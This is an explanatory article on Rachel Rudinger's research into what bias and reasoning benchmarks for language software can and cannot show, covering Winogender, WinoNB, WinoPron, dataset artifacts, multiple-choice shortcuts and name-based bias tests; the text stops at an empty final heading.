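# Rachel Rudinger on what bias benchmarks can and cannot show

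## What did Rudinger's first bias test claim to prove?

Rachel Rudinger is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, where she became an associate professor in July 2026. She works on natural language processing, which deals with software for human language. The university's *Department of Computer Science Announces 11 Faculty Promotions* (2026) lists commonsense reasoning and social bias in AI systems among her fields. In 2018, a year before she received her doctorate from Johns Hopkins University, she was first author of a paper that introduced one of the earliest widely used tests of gender bias in language software. She and various co-authors have since studied the weaknesses of such tests. Her views on the subject come from papers rather than interviews. Nearly all the papers have several authors, so most of the opinions in them belong to a group.

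A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text which words are likely to appear in a given place. Researchers compare these programs using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items given to every system. A bias benchmark is meant to show whether a language system treats social groups differently.

Rudinger's first bias benchmark dealt with coreference resolution, the task of working out which person or thing a pronoun refers to. In "The dog chased the cat until it climbed a tree", for example, "it" is the cat. Large language models now do this task, but in 2018 specialised programs usually did it, and Rudinger and her co-authors tested three of them. They used minimal pairs, which are pairs of test sentences that differ only in the word that signals a person's group, so if a program gives one answer for "he" and another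 for "she", the pronoun must account for the difference.

### The Winogender schemas

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) begins with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who receives his injured son at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own child. The surgeon is the boy's mother, which most people reportedly fail to see. A well-known coreference program from Stanford failed in a similar way. Given the same sentence with a male, neutral or female pronoun, it linked only the male and neutral pronouns to "the surgeon".

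To look for such failures systematically, the team wrote templates, which are sentences with a blank that different words can fill. Each template has a person with an occupation, a second person and a pronoun. In the pair for "paramedic", the paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late" or "even though she was already dead". Readers can tell by common sense that "she" is the paramedic in the first sentence and the passenger in the second, and replacing "she" with "he" or "they" changes neither answer. The team called the templates Winogender schemas because the format comes from the Winograd schemas, an earlier set of pronoun puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines.

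The team chose 60 occupations for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women, and wrote two sentence templates for each, 120 in all. They filled in each template with every combination of three pronouns (female, male and neutral) and two ways of referring to the other person in the sentence, a specific one such as "the passenger" and the word "someone", which produced 720 sentences.

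The design depends on gender being irrelevant to the right answer, so the team checked this with people. Ten paid online workers judged each sentence, and 94.9% of the 7,200 judgements matched the intended answer. By majority vote, the workers chose the intended answer for 718 of the 720 sentences. Both exceptions used "they", so neither affects the comparison of male and female pronouns.

The three programs did much worse. One followed hand-written rules, one used statistical features, and one was a neural network, which learns its own features from data. All three are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

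| Program (2018) | Male-female pairs resolved differently | Male pronoun matched to the occupation | Female pronoun matched to the occupation | Correlation with women's share of employment | Correlation with women's share of mentions in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 68% | 72% | 29% | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Statistical | 28% | 71% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Neural | 13% | 87% | 80% | 0.31 | 0.35 |

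It is easy to read too much into the first column. A program that answered every sentence by coin toss would change its answer in half of the pairs without favouring either sex. A program that always chose the occupation would never change its answer, but would get half the sentences wrong. The neural program's 13% is weak evidence of fairness because the program was not far from this second case. It picked the occupation more than 80% of the time, although the occupation was the right answer only half the time.

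The direction of the errors is better evidence of bias. For each occupation, the team computed how much more readily a program attached female pronouns to it than male ones, and compared the result with the actual share of women in the job. All the correlations were positive, ranging from a modest 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between occupations, to 0.87, which accounts for three quarters. Every program also did worse on sentences in which the right answer went against the occupation's majority sex. Among sentences with female pronouns, the rule-based program got 10.0% of these right, compared with 38.3% of the others.

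The strongest correlations are with text because all three programs drew on the same list of English nouns, which recorded how often each noun went with male and female pronouns in a large collection of web news. In *Bias in Text*, the slides of a seminar some months before the paper appeared, Rudinger (2017) had warned against confusing the statistics of text with those of the world. People tend to leave out what everyone expects, so a writer will mention that a pencil is blue but seldom that it is yellow. The example in the 2018 paper is "manager". Women held 38.5% of managers' jobs in the United States, but only 5.18% of the mentions of managers in the news text were female, and no manager was female in the output of the three programs. A coreference program has to choose one person or the other, so a lopsided statistic can turn into an absolute rule. The evidence for the drop from 5.18%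 to zero is thin, however, because the benchmark has only four sentences with a female pronoun for each occupation.

### What a positive and a negative result are worth

Rudinger and colleagues closed by stating a limit of their test. They described the schemas as having "high positive predictive value and low negative predictive value". Positive predictive value is the share of systems that really are biased among those in which the test finds bias. Negative predictive value is the share that really are free of bias among those in which the test finds none.

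Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 systems are biased, and that the test flags 40 of those 80 along with 1 of the 20 unbiased systems. Of the 41 flagged systems, 40 are biased, or about 98%. Of the 59 systems that pass, only 19 are unbiased, or about 32%, so a developer who assumed that a passing system was unbiased would be wrong about two times out of three.

Both values depend on how common bias is as well as on the test. If the same test, which catches half of the biased systems and wrongly flags one unbiased system in twenty, were run on 1,000 systems of which only 100 were biased (these numbers are invented too), it would flag 50 biased systems and 45 unbiased ones. A positive result would then be right just over half the time, while 855 of the 905 passes would be correct. Anyone who calls the positive predictive value high is therefore assuming either that bias is widespread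 or that false alarms are very rare. Rudinger and colleagues gave no figure for either value, and nobody could have calculated one without an independent way of knowing which systems are biased.

Their case rests on the test's design. If the pronoun's gender has no bearing on the right answer, a program whose answers follow gender is making mistakes that involve gender, and a pattern of such mistakes has few explanations other than bias. A clean result is much weaker evidence that a program is unbiased, because the schemas cover only one task, one language and 60 occupations, and a program that passes can still be biased elsewhere. A hand-written test can also catch only the stereotypes its designers thought of.

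In *Winogender Schemas*, the notes that accompany the downloadable data, Rudinger (2018) repeated the caution word for word and introduced it as "an important note". In 2019 she and other co-authors attached the same caution to a test of sentence encoders, programs that turn sentences into lists of numbers.

The team set a second limit, on what the human check could show. They called human judgement a "lower bound", reasoning that people carry implicit biases of their own, as the surgeon riddle shows. Workers who correctly resolve a simple sentence about a paramedic may still hesitate over the riddle. A program that does worse than the workers on simple sentences has failed a minimum standard, but one that matches their 94.9% has only done as well as people who are themselves biased, which the team did not take to be the goal.

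When Rudinger speaks only for herself, she stresses how difficult measurement is. In November 2023 she gave a talk called "On the Challenges of Measuring Gender Bias in Language Models", in a series where speakers were asked to look back on prominent earlier work. The abstract, in the Language Science Center's *Language Science Lunch Talk* (2023), opens with the question of why ChatGPT takes a brother for a doctor and a sister for a nurse, and says she will give her perspective on what makes such bias hard to measure. In the University of Maryland's news item *Rachel Rudinger Receives NSF CAREER Award*, she says that shortcomings in the accuracy, fairness and cultural range of language models' everyday reasoning are "real but difficult to measure". Rudinger (2025), in *Robust, Fair, and Culturally-Aware Commonsense Reasoning for NLP*, wrote that valid measurement "is not a simple task", though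 she was referring to common sense and reasoning under uncertainty, not bias.

### A bias that the first test could not find

Many nonbinary people use "they" as their personal pronoun. The Winogender schemas include "they", but both candidates in every sentence are individuals, so the schemas can't test whether a program mistakes the pronoun for a plural. Four years after the first paper, Baumler and Rudinger (2022) built a benchmark called WinoNB to test for this mistake, described in *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution*.

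Baumler and Rudinger rewrote sentences from four existing collections, including Winogender, so that one candidate for the pronoun was a group and the other a named person. In the new version of the paramedic sentence, several paramedics try to help Riley "even though they were already dead", where "they" can only mean Riley. This produced 4,077 templates, which they filled with 15 first names, some common for boys, some for girls and some for neither. A fluent English speaker who resolved a random sample of 100 templates got 96% right.

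The five coreference systems that Baumler and Rudinger tested were right between 85% and 99% of the time when "they" meant the group. When it meant the named person, the best system was right 14.5% of the time and three were right about 1% of the time. Replacing the name with "someone" raised the average to 31.2%, so some of the systems could handle a singular "they" for an unknown person but mostly failed when the person had a name. Baumler and Rudinger suspected that the training data caused the failures. All five systems had been trained for coreference on a collection that draws heavily on newswire and magazines. In a sample of 100 sentences from it with "they" or "them", the researchers found none where the pronoun referred to a single named person. The two systems that did best had also been trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books, where such uses may occur. The study did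 not test this explanation, though it is plausible.

A system could have passed the Winogender schemas in 2018 and still failed nonbinary people almost every time, which is what a low negative predictive value means in practice. Baumler and Rudinger say their own benchmark, WinoNB, has the same limit: it can show bias against nonbinary people but not its absence. WinoNB works only because "they" can be singular or plural, so it cannot cover newer pronouns such as "xe". A system might do well on it and still mishandle everyone who uses those pronouns.

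### The repair of 2024

By then, researchers had translated the original schemas into Swedish and adapted them to study machine translation, inference between sentences and the internal associations of language models. In *WINOPRON*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) credited the schemas' popularity to their careful construction, and then listed their flaws.

One fault is that the templates use grammatical forms unevenly. Of the 120 templates, 89 use a subject pronoun ("he"), 27 a possessive ("his") and only 4 an object pronoun ("him"), yet the 2018 analysis treated all three alike. Some pairs also break the rule that both templates must be identical up to the pronoun. In the pair for "counselor", the counselor discloses something to the patient in one sentence and the patient discloses something to the counselor in the other, so the right answer is the first-named person both times. Gautam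 (2026), in *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, pointed out that a program could get such pairs right by always choosing the first person. In 17% of the templates, the verb has to change along with the pronoun ("he was", "they were"), so the sentences with "they" are not true minimal pairs. There were also typing errors.

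The repaired set, WinoPron, has 360 templates, split equally between the three forms, and adds the pronoun "xe", for 1,440 sentences. All nine systems that Gautam and colleagues tested scored lower on it than on the original, by 10 points out of 100 on average. The old errors don't explain the whole drop, because the new set also contains harder material. LingMess, a specialist coreference system, fell from 85.5 to 64.4, but it scored 79.2 on "he" and 8.5 on "xe". One version of FLAN-T5, a general language model, scored 97.4 on the old sentences and 94.7 on the new ones with subject pronouns. Its score fell further on the new sentences with object pronouns, to 82.5.

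The results on bias are harder to reconcile with the original claim. Gautam and colleagues wanted to separate bias from a general inability to resolve pronouns, so they counted only template pairs that a system resolved correctly with at least one pronoun, then looked for other pronouns with which it failed on the same pair. They tested two sizes of a model called SpanBERT. The occupations that a model tended to link with a pronoun, or avoid linking with it, mostly differed between the pronoun's grammatical forms. The smaller model tended to link "manager" with "them" but avoid linking it with "their". For the larger model, there was no overlap between the biased occupations for "she" and those for "her" as an object. If the model represented both words as standing for women, the two lists should look alike. Gautam and colleagues concluded that bias towards pronouns is different from bias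 towards people of a given gender, and that researchers who infer the second from the first should justify the inference.

The faults in pairing do little harm to the "high positive" half of the 2018 claim. A program that always guesses the first person mentioned gives the same answer for "he" and "she", so such a fault hides bias or makes a weak program look better, but does not make an unbiased program look biased. A typing error that appears in both halves of a minimal pair cannot explain a difference between them. The changed verbs do weaken any comparison with "they", but the 68%, 28% and 13% come from male and female pronouns only. The repair does not remove a smaller problem. In English, "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so in about a quarter of the original templates the male and female pronouns differ in grammar as well as in gender.

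The meaning of a positive result suffers more. The schemas can still show that a program's answers depend on whether a sentence contains "he" or "she", and the correlations with employment show that in 2018 this dependence followed stereotypes. But two templates per occupation are not enough evidence for a general statement, such as that a program does not believe women can be managers. Gautam and colleagues took a similar view of their own set, in which each occupation yields a single point in a wider distribution of possible results. They noted that tests built on few templates can give different results after small wording changes that don't affect the meaning. They nevertheless used the sentence about high positive and low negative predictive value to describe WinoPron. They thanked Rudinger for comments on the paper, and she was later one of the three reviewers of Gautam's thesis, but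 neither fact shows whether she accepts the criticism.

Newer models have made the other half of the claim more important in practice. In the thesis, Gautam found that large language models can often pick the right pronoun in simple passages despite stereotypes, but become unreliable once the text mentions a second person. A model that already scores 97 on the original schemas has little room to show a difference between "he" and "she", so the test can now return little besides a pass, the result its authors trusted least.

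## Do flaws in a dataset make its scores meaningless?

Even the small, hand-written set of Winogender templates had faults. Most datasets in the field are far larger, and their makers often pay online workers to write the items. The workers' habits, including stereotypes, end up in the data. Rudinger and various co-authors have studied how such flaws affect models' scores. Most of these studies deal with reasoning, so applying them to bias benchmarks takes an extra step.

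### Stereotypes in the Stanford corpus

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). For example, "He is eating food" is neutral given the premise "A man is sitting in a dim restaurant", since it may be true or false. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, contains 570,000 such pairs. Its makers showed online workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked them to write new captions that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false.

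Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, suspected that this procedure invites stereotypes. A worker who has to write something that might be true of an unseen woman has little to go on except general ideas about women. To look for the effect, they compared the words in the original captions with the words that workers wrote in response, using a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

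PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [ P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) × P(w₂)) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of finding the caption word w₁ paired with the worker's word w₂. The bottom is what that probability would be if the two words were unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a million word pairs, that "women" is the caption word in 10,000 of them and that "gossip" is the worker's word in 200. We would expect the two to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 16 times, the ratio is 8 and the PMI, using base-2 logarithms, is 3, where 0 would mean no association.

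In the real data, "actresses", "husbands" and "gossip" were among the five words most strongly associated with "women". The top five for "men" included "supervisors" and "contractors", although neither association was statistically significant. Gender stereotypes seemed strongest in the neutral sentences, where the association between "engineers" and "men" was significant. In some single items, the bias was clear without statistics. For a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, a worker wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as something that might be true.

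The evidence on race was weaker, partly because many workers wrote a false caption by replacing one race with another. Rudinger and colleagues warned that stereotypes they had not found might still be there, but in too few examples to detect. Rudinger gave a similar warning about the Winogender schemas a year later. They examined only text, and although they expected models trained on SNLI to pick up the stereotypes, they did not train one to check.

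Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) applied the same method to versions of SNLI written by language models and found that words for men were associated with violence, work and physical activity, as in the human-written version.

### Guessing without the premise

If workers write predictably, a program may be able to guess the label from their sentence alone. Poliak, Naradowsky, Rudinger and colleagues tested this on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). They trained a neural network on the hypotheses and never showed it a premise. On six of the ten datasets, it still did better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI it got 69% right, against 34% for always guessing the most common label.

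Researchers call an accidental pattern that gives away the answer an artifact. In the SNLI data that Poliak and colleagues counted, the word "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions too. Most of the photos show people doing something, so the easiest way to write a false caption is to say they are sleeping. But some of the network's success came from knowledge about the world rather than artifacts. In another dataset, it correctly classified "experts" as sentient and a "campaign" as not sentient, which doesn't require a premise.

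Results like these led many researchers to doubt that models trained on such data could reason at all. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argued that this doubt went too far, and they named the 2018 paper that Rudinger had co-written as one of its sources. They compared a model to a student who learns from exercises that allow cheating. The student has to cheat if the teacher hides half of each exercise, but may still learn to do the exercises properly when shown the whole of each one.

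To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger took items that a program had got right, either from the second part alone or from simple word patterns, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. In one item, the premise had a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is true. A model that ignores the premise will repeat its old answer and be wrong. They edited 600 items by hand, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

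They tested RoBERTa, which had been trained on the original, flawed data. It got at least 75% right for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. So the artifacts had not stopped the model from using the context, though it did so unreliably. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that scores from partial inputs are "agnostic warning signs" that a model could be ignoring the context, and that further tests are needed to establish whether it does.

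In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues repeated the exercise with more tasks and datasets and got a more mixed result. Some models that saw the full input still relied on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data. This limits how far the 2022 result generalizes, but it supports the method, since only tests with altered inputs could show when models relied on the shortcut and when they didn't.

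### Multiple-choice tests

The same two steps recurred with large language models, which researchers often compare on multiple-choice questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer choices from three well-known benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always guessing the most common answer, by up to 0.33 where a perfect score is 1. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answers were right.

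The team then looked for explanations. Memorisation was unlikely, because the models did little better than the baseline when they saw the question with four blank or identical choices. On two of the benchmarks, the models did worse when they judged each choice separately, which suggests that they were comparing the choices with one another. Sometimes a model could work out the missing question. In 43 cases, one model invented an answerable question and then picked the official answer, and 42% of those invented questions meant the same as the real one.

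Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, took the second step. They built a contrast set, in which paired items have the same two choices but different questions, so that "the sun" is right in one and "the rain" in the other. A model that ignores the question can do no better than chance on such a set. The Winogender templates come in pairs for a similar reason. Balepur and Rudinger assembled 820 questions from existing benchmarks and gave them, with the choices, to 12 models. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original questions. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many worked examples the models saw. A tau of 0.88 means that about 62 of the 66 possible pairs of models stayed in the same order.

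Balepur and Rudinger concluded that no model's rank was due mainly to the shortcut. The comparison of ranks is good evidence that no model relied on the shortcut much more than the others did. It is weaker evidence about how much they all relied on it, because a shortcut that helps every model equally doesn't change their order.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 newer models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. All still scored well above chance when shown only the answer choices. GPT-5 got 56% right this way on a benchmark of school science questions. In the written reasoning, the team found some shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed a question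 and chose the right answer on the science benchmark, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the team treated it only as soft evidence. They concluded that success without the question does not always mean the benchmark is flawed.

Other flaws do change rankings. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), again including Rudinger, used language models to check 12 benchmarks for questions that were already online, shortcuts in the answer choices, and breaches of 19 rules that educators use when writing exams. They found that 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were online. Models tended to score higher on questions that were online and lower on badly written ones, and removing the badly written ones changed the models'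 ranking more than chance would. These figures are estimates, since the automatic checker agreed with human labels on 71% to 82% of items, depending on the flaw. Repairs also introduced new flaws. For one revised benchmark, a model had written harder wrong answers, some of which were implausible or also correct.

### Who decides the right answer?

A model can understand a question and still be marked wrong because the official answer is poor. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Palta, Wiegreffe, Rudinger and colleagues collected 5,000 ratings of how plausible the answers to 250 commonsense questions were. For more than 20% of the questions, the answer that people rated most plausible was not the official one. These questions were more often ambiguous or had answers that did not fit them, and language models performed poorly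 and inconsistently on them. A low score on such questions is poor evidence that a model lacks common sense.

For other questions, the right answer depends on who is asked. In *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (2024), Acquaye, An and Rudinger built a set of 525 multiple-choice questions with people in Ghana and the United States, who wrote answers, rated them and chose the best. Agreement within each country was high. All the models tested preferred the American answers. When a question named the country, the models adapted somewhat but still did better when that country was the United States. If the benchmark had accepted only one answer per question, written by Americans, it would have counted this preference as accuracy.

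Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) criticized multiple-choice evaluation more broadly in a position paper, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* They objected first that picking from a list is unlike most of what people ask language models to do, leaves part of a model's knowledge untested, and suits subjective questions badly. They would rather have models write and explain their own answers, but they did not want to abandon multiple choice where it is still useful. They named four faults in the datasets: leaked questions, questions without a proper answer, shortcuts, and questions that have become too easy. Their remedies come from educational testing and include rules for writing questions, scoring that discourages guessing, and item response theory, a statistical method for estimating how hard each question is.

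### From reasoning tests to bias tests

Of these studies, only the 2017 study of SNLI, its 2025 follow-up and the Ghana-US test set concern social or cultural bias. The others concern reasoning and knowledge, or multiple-choice testing in general. Their arguments also apply to bias benchmarks, though their numbers may not. A model might pass a multiple-choice bias benchmark by always picking the option that avoids an answer, but that possibility does not prove that any model does so. Unlike most reasoning tests, bias benchmarks also include many questions that deliberately have no right answer. If a model has to choose anyway, the format may produce part of the preference that the test records.

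*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) provides direct evidence that a bias benchmark's construction affects its scores. It altered a benchmark built on natural language inference, which asks, for instance, whether "The doctor bought a bagel" implies "The man bought a bagel". Adding a negation cut one model's measured bias by 28 points and reversed its ranking against another model. So although model rankings held on Balepur and Rudinger's contrast set, rankings by bias may be less stable.

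*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of forced choice by rewriting existing bias benchmarks in two forms. In the isolated form, a model answers yes or no about one person, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher. In the comparative form, it has to choose between Mary and James. The questions give no grounds for preferring either. Each model's score is the difference between its preferences for the two sides, where 0 means equal treatment and 1 or −1 means the model always favours the same side.

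On RedditBias, a set of stereotyped sentences and their opposites, the ten main models scored between 0.51 and 0.82 on gender in the comparative form and at most 0.16 in the isolated form. These models were told to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the comparative scores fell to 0.22 or less. When the text contained enough information to settle the answer, the difference between the two forms disappeared. The direction of the bias also varied, and in questions about who should receive some advantage, the models tended to favour women.

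The comparative scores reflect more than the format. When models claimed to pick at random, Marcuzzi and colleagues swapped the order of the options and checked whether the choice followed the group or the position. In 45 of 50 combinations of model and benchmark, it followed the group clearly more often than chance would predict. The forced choice therefore exposes a preference, though one that appears mainly when a model has to decide without relevant information. Letting models decline to answer hid this preference but did not reliably remove it, since on some benchmarks the answers they did give were at least as lopsided as before. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

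A later experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), included some of those. It had five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients under different names, either by rating them singly or by ranking them side by side. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference, and ranking did not reveal a bias that rating had missed. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic effect they measured. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and in their main ranking test used candidates of different quality, which gave the models a relevant basis for choosing. Marcuzzi and colleagues had found the smallest gaps under similar conditions, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

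Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial disparities of known size to the patient rankings and checked whether their analysis found them, which the Winogender team could not do in 2018. The analysis reliably recovered disparities of a quarter of a standard deviation or more, but could not tell the smallest ones from zero. This check shows how large a disparity has to be for the statistics to detect it, but not whether the questions would bring out a bias that a model has.

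## What does a test measure when a first name stands for a group?

Many bias tests, including Vohra and Ravikiran's, signal race or gender only through people's names. In this method, called name substitution, researchers swap first names in an otherwise identical text to see whether the output changes. The name is a proxy, something researchers measure in place of what they care about, usually race or gender.

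Social scientists used the method on people first. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan asked in the title of a paper whether Emily and Greg were more employable than Lakisha and Jamal. Otherwise comparable applicants got about 50% more callbacks if they had white-sounding names, as Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) recount in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*

Haozhe An's doctoral dissertation, *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (2025), makes the case for testing language models by changing the names in a text. Rudinger supervised the dissertation, which draws on five papers they co-wrote. It argues that if changing a name doesn't change a text's meaning, a fair model's answer should stay the same. A program can make thousands of these changes without anyone writing new test items, and real applications contain names.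 The argument works only if the name is irrelevant to the task. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) points out that a model should give different birth years for Adam Smith and Bessie Smith.

Even where the name is irrelevant, it is a less precise tool than a pronoun. "He" and "she" differ in little except gender, whereas "Emily" and "Lakisha" also differ in how common they are and who else has had the name. If the output changes, the model has responded to the name, but finding out which property of the name caused the change takes further work.

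### Names with famous owners

A first name can be associated with a famous person as well as with a group. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave first names to language models of the time and examined how the models continued the text. After the single word "Donald", GPT2-XL gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. The figure rose to 99.0% when the text began as a CNN report, which is reasonable, but it was still 34.1% when the text introduced Donald as the writer's best friend. After "Richard" alone, the most likely continuation completed the name of the white supremacist Richard B. Spencer.

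The effect depended on the model's training data. Across four kinds of opening, GPT2-XL, which was trained on web pages, completed the names of people in the news 44.7% of the time. An earlier model trained on fiction did so 5.3% of the time.

The team then had each model continue the phrase "Donald is a" 50 times, and did the same with more than a hundred other names. They removed the name from the resulting texts and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two names a text had started from. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier's average score on GPT2-XL's texts was 0.55, but it reached 0.92 for "Donald" and 0.97 for "Bernie". The texts about Donald were also more negative than average, though less negative than those about Alice.

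To see whether this affected a practical task, Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short reading-comprehension templates, each with two named people, and counted how often a model changed its answer when they swapped the two names. Models trained on SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions, changed between 7.3% and 15.7% of their answers. One of them changed 54.4% on the five worst templates. Models trained on Winogrande, a large collection of pronoun puzzles, changed at most 2.5%. The team guessed that Winogrande's many examples with names of unknown people had taught the models to ignore whom a name might refer to.

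All these swaps were between names of the same gender, so gender bias cannot explain their effect. But a careless gender test could easily pick up the same effect. If "Hillary" is on the list of women's names, some of what the test records as an attitude to women may be an attitude to Hillary Clinton. Test designers can reduce the problem by leaving out the most famous names and using long lists. However, the names in the 2020 study were mostly common and stereotypically white, and the team noted that very rare names, which matter more for minorities, might give different results.

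### Stereotypes that nobody listed

Most bias tests, like the Winogender schemas, can find only the stereotypes their designers had in mind. In *SODAPOP* (An, Li et al., 2023), Rudinger and her colleagues tried to remove this limit by letting a program supply the stereotypes.

SODAPOP builds its tests from Social IQa, a set of 37,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. It puts a name into one of these situations and takes the correct answer to a question about it, such as "How would you describe Nancy?" It blanks out up to three words of that answer, and a language model fills the gaps with words that fit the sentence. This produces thousands of wrong answers with varied vocabulary. SODAPOP then gives the model under test the correct answer and two of the wrong ones, and records which wrong answers the model chooses.

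The score for a word *w* and a name *n* is a success rate:

SR(*w*, *n*) = wrong answers containing *w* that fool the model when the name is *n* / all wrong answers containing *w* offered with *n*

An and Rudinger illustrate this with the word "violent" and the name "Nichelle". The program generated 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent" for that name, and the model chose 183 of them. That is a success rate of 3.35%, though the paper prints 3.28%. The rate means little by itself, since the model makes some mistakes with every name. To test whether the model chooses answers with "violent" more often for some groups of names than for others, SODAPOP averages the success rates within each group and divides the difference between two groups' averages by the mean of those averages.

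With 220 names and 50 situations, the test had 19.2 million questions for a version of BERT, a model from 2018. Compared with white women's names, the words that worked best for Black women's names included "dead" and "violent", but also "innocent" and "cousin". For white women's names, they included "outgoing" and "funny". The contrast was clearer in a single situation, with "vicious" and "brutal" for Black women's names and "educated" and "caring" for white women's names.

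These differences are statistically solid but small, and their direction is more informative than their size. The relative difference for "violent" was 0.039, which at a success rate like Nichelle's would mean little more than one extra mistake per thousand questions. An and colleagues also tested models that other researchers' methods had supposedly rid of bias, and found largely the same pattern. After one method aimed at racial bias, the figure for "violent" was 0.041.

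People still have to choose the groups for SODAPOP and decide whether a word such as "cousin" reflects a stereotype. Its developers warned against using it to conclude that a model has no bias, much as Rudinger and colleagues had about the Winogender schemas.

### Common names and names in pieces

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common name is often a single token, while a rarer one has to be split into several. For example, a model may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". In the United States, white people's and men's names are more often single tokens than other names are. When a test compares "Nancy" with "Nichelle", what looks like an effect of race may therefore be an effect of splitting the name.

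To separate the two, An and Rudinger chose 686 names and sorted them by race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens, with up to 30 names in each group. They ran SODAPOP on each name to get a profile of 736 success rates, one for each word. Then they compared pairs of groups that differed in only one factor. For each pair, they averaged the profiles of three random names from each group and assigned every name to the closer average. If the model treated the two groups alike, about half the names would end up in the right group.

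In most comparisons, nearly all of them did. Black and white women's names were perfectly separable even when every name was a single token. Names of the same race and gender were separable by number of tokens. One exception was single-token names of Asian men and Asian women, which could not be told apart. Results for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were similar but weaker, perhaps because those models split names differently.

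Tiny but consistent differences in hundreds of success rates can be enough to separate two groups almost perfectly, and the separation does not show which group fares worse. An and Rudinger also did not sort the names by how common they are, which is related to the number of tokens. The result does answer the objection that prompted the study, since splitting cannot explain differences between names that the model does not split.

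As a remedy, An and Rudinger also copied the training questions with new names, so that every group and token length appeared equally often, and retrained BERT on the resulting set, which was many times the original size. The groups remained about as separable as before. They inferred that the model acquires most of its name biases from the general text it is trained on before the questions.

They concluded that both factors matter, and that a system will keep treating disadvantaged groups unfairly unless developers deal with both. They added that the unfairness would remain even if splitting were the main cause. Someone whose name a model associates with violence is no better off if the association comes from how the name is split. A researcher who wants to know what a model has learned about race has to control for the number of tokens as a confounding factor, but that number is part of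 the mechanism when the question is how the model treats people called Nichelle.

Newer models have the same imbalance. Nayeem and Rafiei checked nearly half a million first names against the vocabularies of 12 model families or versions. Among fairly common names with a clear group association, 64.8% of white men's names were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 12.1% of Black women's. The racial gap shrank but did not disappear when they accounted for the names' frequency and length.

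Nayeem and Rafiei then made 200 pairs of names, each from the same racial and gender group. One name in each pair was a single token and the other was not, but the two were matched on frequency, length and other features. In three recent open models, they measured how strongly the internal state midway through processing favoured adjectives such as "excellent" or "worried" in texts about fellowships, jobs, medical assessments and loans. The results for the two kinds of name differed systematically in all eight groups. They do not claim that splitting a name into several tokens causes the difference, because nobody outside the companies knows how often each name occurred in the training text. But researchers who match names on race, gender and popularity can no longer assume they have matched everything relevant.

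### People whom names do not reach

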